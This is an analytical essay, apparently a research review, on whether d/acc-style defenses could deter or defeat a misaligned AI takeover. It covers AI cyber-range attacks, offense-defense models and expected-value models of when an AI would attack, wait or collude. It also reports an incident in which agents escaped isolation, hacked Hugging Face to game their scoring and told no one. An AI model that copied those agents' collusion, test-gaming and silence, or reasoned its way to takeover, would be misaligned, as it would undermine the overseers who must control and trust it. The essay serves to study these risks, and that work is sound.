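If the argument is right, more capable attackers should break into hardened systems more often, by routes the builders had not thought of. People can check this with existing AIs. Before a test, the builders could list every route they can imagine, and afterward count the successful attacks that used other routes.

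Demski's argument would be weaker if hardened systems held out through several generations of stronger attackers, if nearly every successful attack was already on the list, or if weaker AIs could reliably defend a system against stronger ones. These results wouldn't prove much about an AI far more capable than any tested. But someone who dismisses them all in advance can't treat the break-ins as confirmation either.

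### AI attackers against defended networks

A test published in December 2026 supports Demski. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs AI models against cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

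*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

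The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that it had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion. One important protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked recent updates, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could have made the attackers stronger.

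The models found routes that the builders had not planted, as Demski's argument predicts. But a setup mistake is a familiar kind of weakness, even if nobody had noticed this one, and is much less surprising than gunpowder was to the Aztecs. The result shows that AIs can find unforeseen openings, though it is only weak evidence that they would find entirely new kinds of attack.

An attacker also doesn't need a new kind of attack when old ones work. In the summer of 2026, models from four AI companies got into real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords and other credentials.

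RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing AI attackers against active defenders, since models may soon beat all the ranges that don't fight back. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, did this in April with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. On two networks, they counted how many targets it captured in an hour:

| Network | No defender | An AI guarding one machine | AIs guarding every machine |
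|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine hardly helped on the larger network, because the attacker went around it. Guarding all of them stopped the attack completely, and a single AI controlling every machine did this as well as 30 separate ones. But on the 30-machine network, the defenders succeeded by making every server unreachable. That might be acceptable for a ventilation controller that can run on its own, but not for a hospital whose doctors need their records.

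The researchers also ran two larger exercises like those armies and companies use for training. On a military network, the attacker captured all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI did. On a company network, Opus 4.6 as the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed.

The results for a smaller model, alias2-mini, are especially relevant to Buterin's hope that a weaker AI can hold off a stronger one. It captured nothing when it attacked the networks in the table, but it defended them as well as Opus 4.6 did. It also held the military network, helped by protections already in place. On the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

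These defenders had large advantages. They knew the whole network and had administrator access to it, and in the two larger exercises they started 30 minutes early. Several of the researchers also work for the company behind alias2-mini. Still, the experiments show that knowing the network can make up for some difference in ability when the task is mostly locking systems down and requires little judgment.

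Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cybersecurity services, also tested attackers against a defended network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos, out of 18 American and Chinese models, got all the way through in the original round. The models had no supporting software. In an updated edition of its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen replaced some of the original rankings and warned that testing models alone understates the danger.

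The AISI test had a much stronger attacker than the April experiments but no active defenders. An experiment with both a strong attacker and active defenders would be far more informative about hardened targets.

### What happens when both sides invest more?

The table of guarded machines fits a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe described in theory in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their models, when attackers and defenders both spend more, the attacker gains at first because the defender still has gaps. Eventually the defender covers them all, and more spending on both sides then helps the defender.

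Their model of software flaws is simple. A system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If each side's discoveries are random and independent, the attacker ends up with about *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) usable flaws. For a system with 1,000 flaws:

| Flaws the defender fixes | Usable flaws if the attacker finds equally many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds all 1,000 |
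|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 900 |
| 500 | 250 | 500 |
| 900 | 90 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last row supports Buterin, because once the defender has found every flaw, a richer attacker gains nothing by searching harder. But the model assumes that both sides can find the same flaws. A smarter attacker can still exploit any flaws that are too subtle for the defender's AI to find, however much the defender spends, so being smarter is a bigger advantage here than being richer.

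Giving defenders better tools first seems to help. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American companies that got early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian companies that did not. The American companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The extra disclosures did not give attackers more to use, but there is no sign yet that fewer attacks succeeded.

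Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of an invasion. Suppose an attacker could break through a border at ten places, only one division can fight effectively at each place, and defenders can stop a force twice their size. If each side has two divisions, the defender has to spread them out, with 0.2 at each place. The attacker can send one division to each of two places, and the equivalent of 1.2 divisions gets through. If each side has five, the defender has half a division at each place and nothing gets through. Even an attacker with 50 divisions would fail against that defense, because only one can fight effectively at each place.

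The model covers only one round of fighting, which limits the reassurance it offers a small country facing a huge army. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, though they had not studied this in depth. But an attacker with far more factories could keep sending new forces. If the attacker loses two robots for each one the defenders lose, the defenders can hold out only as long as they build at least half as many robots as the attacker.

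In some contests, the defender may never gain the advantage. Suppose the defender has one interceptor for every missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. On average, two missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 200 get through in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defense against swarms of drones is more promising, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several enemies in turn. They call an eventual advantage for the defender plausible but far from certain.

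Kokotajlo thinks that offense generally beats defense when AI is involved. The models suggest that which side wins depends on the kind of attack and how much of the target the defender has covered, so a small piece of software might be safe even if a city is not.

### France against a robot army

Kokotajlo objects that a France with an unhackable power grid would still face Consensus-1's army. He expects that army to be enormous because of an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots, which build more factories. Ordinary economies grow slowly partly because a human workforce can't double in a year, whereas a robot workforce could.

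Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the speed of this growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They thought AIs directing human workers could raise physical production tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories using current physical technology might double about once a year, and advanced nanotechnology might eventually double in days or weeks. These estimates are speculative because nobody has run an economy without human labor.

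Even the yearly doubling would produce a very large force. If the scenario's output of a million robots a month in late 2028 doubled each year, the factories would make about 32 million more by mid-2030. If one in ten were a soldier, the attacker would have about 3 million soldiers and would outnumber France's armed forces, which have roughly 200,000 people, by about 16 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a traditional rule of thumb that an attacker needs to outnumber the defender three to one at the point where it tries to break through.

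France could build robots too. If it had factories as large as its opponent's but started a year later, it would have half as many robots at any given time with yearly doubling, and one for every 4,096 of its opponent's with monthly doubling. France would also start with a much smaller economy than the US or China.

Hardening the grid would still make a clean victory for the AI less likely, and Kokotajlo concedes that a messy war is possible. He doesn't find this reassuring, because the AI would be the better player and also have "the better hand of cards", so humans couldn't use greater resources to make up for having less skill.

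### Would several armies be safer than one?

People could change that by keeping the AI from gaining control of the whole army. For this reason, Lukas Finnveden suggested that different military units run on AI from different companies.

The three-to-one rule gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. Suppose three equally strong forces each use a different AI. If one rebels, it is outnumbered two to one. If two rebel together, they outnumber the third two to one, which may still not be enough to overrun it. With four forces, three rebels would have a three-to-one advantage over the last. These odds apply only if the loyal forces are ready to defend themselves, and an AI that chose the moment could attack while they were unprepared.

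The forces would also need separate factories. If three forces bought all their robots from the same automated factories, whoever controlled those factories could decide which force got replacements.

Even then, Finnveden worried that all these AIs might be misaligned and work together. He supported efforts to make this harder for them, but thought that removing every opportunity would be extremely difficult as the AIs became more superhuman.

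## Would the AIs risk an attack, and would they stick together?

Even an AI that would probably win a war might decide not to start one. Buterin says in *My response to AI 2027* that a likely partial failure is a strong deterrent, so defenses could prevent a war by making it too risky to start, even if they wouldn't win it. He gives the idea a single sentence and doesn't say when it would hold.

### When is an attack a bad bet?

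Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued peace at 60 and a failed attack, after which people would shut it down, at 0. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking is worth 100*p* on average, so the AI attacks only if *p* is above 60 percent. Defenses that cut its chance from 90 to 50 percent would deter it, even though an attack would still have an even chance of succeeding.

For other values, the AI attacks if *p* is greater than (peace − failure)/(success − failure). The answer depends heavily on what the AI already has and what it would lose:

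| The AI's situation | Value of peace | Value of a failed attack | Attacks if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds a strong position | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| It expects people to replace it soon | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| It already controls most of the government | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| It holds a strong position and has hidden copies | 60 | 40 | 33% |

Buterin's claim is about an AI in a strong position, where deterrence works best. An AI about to lose that position has much less reason to be careful. Hidden copies, such as the stolen copy of Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, also weaken deterrence because part of the AI would survive a defeat.

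The model assumes that a failed attack fails completely, but Buterin describes one that partly fails. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, thought an AI could easily tolerate a partial failure. Viliam reasoned that people who survived underground would have to build a stronger economy than the AI's to win the war, and would reveal themselves as soon as they tried.

Suppose the AI values a quick victory at 100, victory in a long war at 80, keeping the peace at 60 and defeat at 0, and that defenses have cut its chance of a quick victory to 20 percent. If it would win three-quarters of the long wars, attacking is worth 20 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 80, or 68, so it attacks. If it would win only half of them, attacking is worth 52, so it keeps the peace. Preventing a quick victory therefore deters an AI only if the people who survive the first strike have a real chance of winning the long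 war, and Kokotajlo doubts that they would.

### Waiting for better odds

An AI that doesn't attack today can still attack next year. Suppose its chance of success is 60 percent now and 90 percent in a year, with a 5 percent risk that people discover its plans in the meantime and shut it down. Waiting gives it an 85.5 percent chance of success (0.95 × 90), which is better for the AI than attacking now or keeping the peace for good, so in this case the defenses only delay the attack.

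In AI 2027, Agent-5 and Consensus-1 both wait for better odds. A patient AI like this is easy to deter for a while, but if its power keeps growing, permanent deterrence is hard.

A delay is still useful if people spend it looking for the plot. In the example, the AI would do better to give up its plans only if the risk of discovery exceeded one-third. Better monitoring and better defenses strengthen each other, because if defenses also kept the AI's chance of success from rising above 70 percent, a risk of discovery of about 14 percent would be enough.

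### Could defenses provoke an attack?

If the AI expects its chances of success to fall, it has a reason to attack sooner. Suppose an attack would succeed 70 percent of the time today, but a program of filters, sensors and secure software will cut this to 40 percent within a year. Attacking now is worth 70 to the AI, and the best it can get by waiting is peace, worth 60, so it attacks now.

This AI already preferred an attack to peace, so it would not have stayed peaceful. Without the program, it might have waited until an attack had a 90 percent chance of success, as in the earlier example, and its overall probability of taking over would have been 85.5 percent. By provoking it early, people lose a year but face a weaker AI, which lowers that probability to 70 percent.

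People would be worse off if they provoked an AI that would otherwise have left them alone. Suppose an AI doesn't attack because its chance of success is 55 percent and isn't rising, and it values peace at 60. If people then prepare to take away its computers, peace might be worth only 40 to it, and attacking becomes the better choice. An improved off switch has this effect, but air filters don't, because they take nothing from an AI that has no plans to spread disease.

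Secrecy would help the defenders while they are building, but defenses can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about them, so ideally the defenders would announce them once they were finished. That might work for a stockpile of masks, but hardly for sensors in every public building, particularly if the AI helps run the government that orders them. An AI in that position could also stop the program by lobbying against it, which would be much safer for the AI than a war.

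### Shutdown, bargaining and war

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a fixed reward each period until people shut it down. The AI can instead accept a one-time loss of reward to seize control, and then nobody can shut it down. In one example, the AI values a reward 1 percent less for each period it has to wait, and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per period. Cooperating is then worth about 50 times the reward for one period, and seizing control is worth 99 times that reward, minus the loss. The AI therefore seizes control unless the loss is more than about 49 times the reward for one period.

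Saklakov also proves that peace can't last if the AI would lose nothing by rebelling and both sides know it. People would try to shut the AI down before it acted. He concludes that avoiding conflict requires the AI to be aligned or sufficiently constrained.

His model assumes that a rebellion always succeeds, so it leaves out the kind of deterrence Buterin has in mind. Adding a chance of failure is simple. If the only downside of rebelling is that failure means immediate shutdown, the AI in his example rebels only when its chance of success is above 51 percent. Defenses that keep its chance below that level could preserve the peace even if the AI is misaligned. If the risk of shutdown were 0.1 percent per period instead of 1 percent, the AI would need a 92 percent chance. The off switch involves the same tradeoff. People need to be able to shut down a dangerous AI, but the more likely they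 are to do it, the more the AI gains by rebelling.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between countries. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so some peaceful deal is usually better for both. James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational leaders may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose an AI would win a war 70 percent of the time, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything they are fighting over. On average, the AI would get 60 percent of the total from fighting and people would get 20 percent. Both would do better with any division that gives the AI between 60 and 80 percent.

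But if the AI will be stronger next year, it can demand more then, and a promise not to demand more is worth little without someone to enforce it. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way around this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that, by default, people and misaligned AIs would each do best by disabling the other. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could trade in many small steps, and each would lose future gains by starting a war. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and let an AI permanently own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that AIs would value such laws partly as protection from each other.

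That protection would also make a misaligned AI much harder to shut down. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that even developers can't see what an AI wants, while the AI has no reason to believe people care about its welfare and no recourse if they break an agreement. Once AIs are more capable than people, people can't enforce an agreement either. Trade gives an AI a reason to keep the peace only while people have something it needs. By 2030 in AI 2027, Consensus-1 has its own factories and robots and would gain little from trading with anyone.

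### Taking over without an attack

An AI that people trust with power may never need to attack. In AI 2027, people lose control to their trusted AI advisers long before the attack, and no filter or virus sensor would have prevented that.

Deterrence might still save lives after such a takeover. An AI that already controls most of the government has little left to win, so under the model's numbers it would attack only if its chance of success were above 95 percent. Buterin's defenses could plausibly keep its chance below that, in which case people would survive but live under an AI they couldn't remove.

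Even this outcome would be unstable if the ruling AI wanted people gone, as Consensus-1 does once it finds them too much of an obstacle to its expansion. The AI could spend years dismantling the defenses. Viliam suggested that it could make preparing for disaster look foolish, distract people with political quarrels or new entertainment, and keep a list of everyone who used air filters. Each step would raise its chance of success without being an act of war. Buterin's defenses can deter an AI in power only if someone else controls them, so deterrence depends on his precondition about local authorities.

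### Would several misaligned AIs work together?

An AI considering an attack also has to think about whether other AIs would join it or side with people, because that affects its chance of success. Lukas Finnveden wrote that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

Another commenter, GideonF, didn't find this obvious. One AI might offer to help people defeat two others in return for 80 percent of all the resources in reachable space. If it joined the other AIs instead, it would split those resources three ways. Finnveden agreed that his own prediction was far from certain, but he doubted that people would make a believable offer of that size.

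Tom Davidson asked why AIs would make deals only with each other. His strongest point is that if just one group of misaligned AIs sided with people, it could expose all the rest, so a conspiracy would need every member to stay loyal. He added that the conspirators would have trouble trusting each other, because they would be planning to break the law and lie to people to seize power, which makes their promises less believable. He compared this to revolutions, after which the winners often turn on each other because nothing enforces agreements anymore.

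Finnveden answered that the AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 solves this problem for OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs because it serves the goals of both.

### What could people offer?

Davidson thought people might be better than a superintelligence at making believable offers, because they have courts and laws they are committed to upholding. A misaligned AI planning a coup can't use those courts to guarantee its promises to its partners. He was not sure of this, since AIs might invent ways of binding themselves to their promises that people refused to use or didn't know about.

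Thane Ruthenis thought no such deal could be real. People could neither check whether a superintelligence meant to keep its side of the deal nor force it to, so it would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis also wouldn't trust any tools it supplied for verifying the deal.

This is a strong objection to a deal in which an AI promises to behave well after it has gained power. It is weaker when people get what they want right away. If an AI tells investigators where another AI has hidden a copy of itself, they can check, then reward the informer without having to trust it later. But people would still have an untrustworthy AI to deal with, and Finnveden warned that at some level of AI capability they would no longer be able to judge which AIs were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge.

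How much people would have to offer an AI to abandon a takeover plot depends on what the AI wants. Suppose three AIs plan a takeover that has a 50 percent chance of success, and they would divide the world equally. An AI that always wants more can expect about 17 percent of the world's resources from the plot, so people would have to offer it more than that. Another AI might be 90 percent satisfied with 1 percent of the resources. With a 50 percent chance of success, the plot offers that AI an expected satisfaction of at most 50 percent, so people could win it over with 1 percent of the resources.

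Davidson and Finnveden came to agree on much of this. Both wanted people to try offering deals and thought deals would be far easier with AIs that have modest wants. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while people might never do so. Finnveden thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that people would make the large offers needed, even if those offers could prevent a takeover.

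They still disagreed about how many people a deal would need. Davidson noted that a few people could pay an AI without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden thought a few people couldn't give an AI weapons to defend its interests, or legal rights that others were unlikely to take back. A serious deal would therefore probably need a government, he thought, though he acknowledged that an AI with modest wants might be happy with a large amount of bitcoin.

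In AI 2027, the leaders who could make such an offer trust their AIs and see no reason to pay them. An AI that wanted to inform on Agent-5 would first have to persuade these leaders that there was a plot.

### The Hugging Face incident

Real AI agents cooperated in breaking their developer's rules in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Many of the test problems were impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work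 for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

The agents were trying to cheat on their tests, not take over the world. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. They organized themselves quickly. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others, who often delegated parts of it. They also developed rules for pausing work and vetoing proposals.

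Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tests but would give the group useful information, and other agents pressed them to do it. Many of the volunteers believed they had little chance of passing anyway, so their sacrifice is less striking. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) notes that they didn't just rely on others' work. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) also emphasize that the agents chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group.

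The group was only partly united. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A few recognized that the attack was wrong and left. When one agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents more often noticed that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

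None of the 1,200 agents is known to have told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. If each agent had independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about one in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1 percent or their decisions were far from independent.

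This counts against Davidson's hope that one informer could expose a conspiracy, but it doesn't test that hope directly. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A thousand copies of one model may amount to only one potential informer. The agents also had a common interest, since a general way to fool the scoring would have helped every agent with an impossible problem. The AIs of two rival companies would have more to disagree about. Also, nobody had offered the agents a reward for reporting the others or an obvious way to do so, and companies could easily try both in future tests.

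The incident also bears on whether AIs can trust each other. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted this within the week under investigation. A signature proves who made a promise but doesn't force anyone to keep it, so signing falls far short of the binding agreements Davidson worried about. Still, the agents set up the practice without any human noticing at the time.

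In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. The company linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, more than a week after the break-in began. It says that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A plotting AI's risk of discovery therefore depends heavily on whether people have turned their monitoring on and take its warnings seriously.

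The findings call for caution. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though copies of the same model had joined the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

Cotra wrote that, in her personal view, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expected that within another six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it while the company handed more and more of its work to AIs. By the time the group controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on the company's AIs, and the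 group could seize power by force.

One reader thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description of the July agents, because they were perhaps just trying very hard to complete their tasks. Cotra says they weren't trying hard to hide from people or pursuing a long-term plan. Her scenario therefore requires agents with more ambitious goals as well as greater abilities. If such agents existed, nearly everything they did before the final step would look like ordinary work, and Buterin's physical defenses would give no warning of it.

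## What should be done if the critique is right, and do the scenario's authors agree?

Buterin ends *My response to AI 2027* with policy advice, most of which follows from his claim that defense becomes unrealistic when one side gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo is much less hopeful about defense, but he still accepts some of the advice.

| Buterin's advice | The part of his argument behind it | A weakness |
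|---|---|---|
| Slow down risky AI, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced hardware | Installing defenses across a whole society takes years | Armed forces may demand an exemption |
| Be warier of opposing open-weight models | New technology helps defenders only if people outside the leading project can use it | Attackers can use the same models |
| Be warier of racing China | A long lead leaves everyone else unable to resist the leader | China might race anyway |
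| Spread AI widely, including through publicly run projects | Local authorities have to run their own protection | AIs with similar training may share a fatal flaw |
| Don't count on a single dominant AI | People need countermeasures in case the leading AI is misaligned | Several misaligned AIs may work together |
| "Armor the sheep" before hunting wolves | An AI could take control of a central defense system | Some threats have no known armor |

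Buterin considers a hardware treaty the least intrusive and most robust way to slow AI development. It would need some of the same tools as his defenses. Treaty inspectors and a city that wants to trust its ventilation controllers both need chips whose activity can be verified. He worries that armed forces and their contractors would get themselves exempted. A treaty with that exemption could be worse than no treaty. If civilian AI stood still for two years while military AI kept doubling in capability every four months, the military would end up with AI 64 times as capable as anything the defenders had.

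Buterin objects to the argument that only the "good guys" should have powerful AI because defense is hopeless. If defense is possible, that policy holds back the people who would have to build the defenses. However, he doesn't think that pushing AI's frontier forward is good just because the resulting models are open-weight.

AI 2027 contains a strong argument for caution about releasing model weights. If Agent-3-mini's weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could train it to help amateurs make a bioweapon. Releasing such a model would be much safer once people had masks, filters and virus sensors, so the order in which a country follows Buterin's advice matters a great deal.

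### Where Kokotajlo agrees

Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines would allow more time to develop and install defensive technology. He also agrees that an "open source bad" mentality becomes riskier, though he gives no reasons. This concession is limited, since someone can think people dismiss open models too quickly without wanting OpenBrain to publish Agent-3.

More importantly, Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry that many people think the only way forward is to build up one AI, make sure it is aligned and help it win the race. When another commenter asked whether he therefore thought defenders could hold off attackers, he answered that he wanted countries to govern the development of advanced AI together. He admitted that this would in a sense create a single dominant power, but only in roughly the way the UN Security Council is one. He thinks joint governance could work even if offense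 generally beats defense, so he can oppose a race for dominance without sharing Buterin's optimism about defense.

Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied in the same discussion that the Security Council was a discouraging example. Each of its five permanent members can veto any resolution, and they include the US and China, the two countries racing to build advanced AI. Weinberger thought a binding treaty was far off unless the UN removed those vetoes, and that agreements between middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were more likely.

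Countries can sign a treaty without the Security Council, so the veto is probably not the main obstacle. But the US and China would both have to want a treaty. An agreement between Canada and the European Union would leave out most of the frontier AI companies.

### Sheep and wolves

Buterin's last piece of advice is to make potential victims harder to hurt instead of trying to find and stop every potential attacker. He is responding to debates about the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some future invention could make it easy for a few people to devastate civilization. Buterin notes that people often assume the only solution is a single power that watches everyone. But in a world with several powers, each would see the others' surveillance and policing as a threat, and a powerful AI could take over any such system and use it to attack.

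Kokotajlo wrote that this might be the only item on the list he disagreed with. He prefers armor when there is a choice, but sometimes there isn't one. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone enough body armor to make murder impossible wouldn't be feasible. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, though it may be tolerable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

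Catching murderers works for two reasons that may not apply to AI. The police are far stronger than any murderer, and society survives the murders that happen before an arrest. Nobody could arrest a misaligned superintelligence without an AI of similar power, and people might not survive its first successful attack. Kokotajlo's strategy addresses this by making sure the strongest AI is aligned from the start. But if people are wrong about that AI, as they are in the race ending, the strategy offers no protection. Armor is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the AI correctly.

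Defenses have gaps too, and the main safeguard against mirror bacteria is still scientists' agreement not to make them. Buterin's hardware treaty also relies on stopping dangerous projects, since someone would have to find forbidden data centers and shut them down. The two men therefore differ less about whether to use both defense and prevention than about which to rely on for superintelligence.

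### Could anyone write the story differently?

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a version of AI 2027 in which the defenses hold, and left open where the story should diverge from the original. He would accept a story in which the misaligned AIs fail to take over even though political and company leaders trust them, or one in which the leaders never come to trust them. He expected Buterin to struggle but hoped to be wrong.

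In AI 2027's slowdown ending, distrust of Agent-4 already saves people, so we would learn little about air filters or secure software from another story like that. To support Buterin's critique, a story would have to start with leaders who trust the wrong AI and still end with people alive and in control. It would also have to explain who builds the defenses, when, and why the misaligned AIs don't stop them.

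Buterin later contributed to the AI Pathways reports of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology. The reports explore alternatives to a race toward superintelligence. Without such a race, many companies, cities and public bodies could build defenses over a decade or more, with no hostile superintelligence opposing them. Defense is far more plausible under those conditions, but they exclude the situation Kokotajlo had asked about. Someone who believes the race will continue can accept everything in such a scenario and still think d/acc would fail.

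The AI Futures Project published its own alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The plan delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads power more widely, which matches two of the main items on Buterin's list.

Plan A also makes Kokotajlo's questions much easier to answer. Companies and governments in many countries could build the defenses. They would have more than 13 years, compared with less than three between Agent-4's arrival and the attack in AI 2027. Even at the pace of 2026, maintainers could clear their backlog of software flaws in that time. Superintelligent AIs couldn't sabotage the work, because they wouldn't exist yet.

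But weaker AIs would exist and would presumably do much of the work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, yet they operated for more than a week before anyone stopped them. People would have to check the defensive work throughout the delay, and the delay would have to last. If one country secretly broke the agreement in 2032, the defenses would face a superintelligence eight years early. Plan A shows how people could get enough time for defense, but it doesn't show that the defenses would save them if they had less time.

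### Alexander's fallback

Scott Alexander, another of AI 2027's authors, took up that possibility in *Against SURA* in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view he was attacking. Under SURA, an AI company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its competitors to continue, its worried employees must quit even if they work on alignment, and a worried country must ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

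He divides the alternatives into Plan A, which covers attempts to get a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so a large share of good outcomes depends on Plan C. Plan C works better if careful companies are ahead. SURA would take them out of the race, which in his view would ruin Plan C and might not even make a global pause more likely.

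An example with invented numbers shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose a global pause has a 20 percent chance of happening, and humanity always survives if it does. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 50 percent if a careful company leads and 20 percent if a careless one does. Keeping the careful company in the race then gives an overall chance of survival of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If it stops and the careless company leads, the chance of a pause has to rise from 20 to 50 percent to reach the same total. Anyone who thinks careful companies make a large difference will therefore need SURA to be very persuasive.

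The result depends heavily on how much good a careful leader does. Its lead might raise people's chances to only 35 percent, because nobody outside the company could resist its AI if the company made a mistake. In that case the overall chance would be 48 percent, and stopping would give the same overall chance if it raised the chance of a pause to 35 percent.

### How long a lead would people get?

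Ryan Greenblatt had labeled plans with a similar set of letters a year earlier, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). It ranks the plans by how much political will they require and how much time they would provide for safety work. The last column of the table is a rough guess at which defenses could be ready in that time, based on how long similar work has taken.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Defenses that might be ready |
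|---|---|---|
| A: Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Clean air, virus sensors and verified software in most important places |
| B: The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Masks for essential workers and verified software for the most important systems |
| C: The leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Fixes for the most dangerous software flaws |
| D: A small team inside a company does what it can | Little or none | Whatever people had already installed |

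Greenblatt expects the company in his Plan C to use its months of lead for alignment work and then quickly hand that work over to AIs, possibly in a "janky" way. Alexander's Plan C is broader because it includes every strategy without a global pause. But if the lead is as short as in Greenblatt's version, it would end before a country could equip its buildings. Even writing and installing the fix for one serious software flaw can take about five months.

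Under Plan C, as Buterin summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes superintelligent in a truly dangerous way. They then use up their lead on safety work and release the resulting AI at the last possible moment.

That last moment would be hard to identify. A leader that thinks it is six months ahead, but could be wrong by two months either way, can safely count on only four. If it uses all six, a careless company may already have had a dangerous AI for two months. The agreement to pause could also fail. If three careful companies each independently had an 80 percent chance of keeping it, all three would keep it only about half the time. Theft of the AI's weights could end the lead overnight, as nearly happens to OpenBrain in February 2027.

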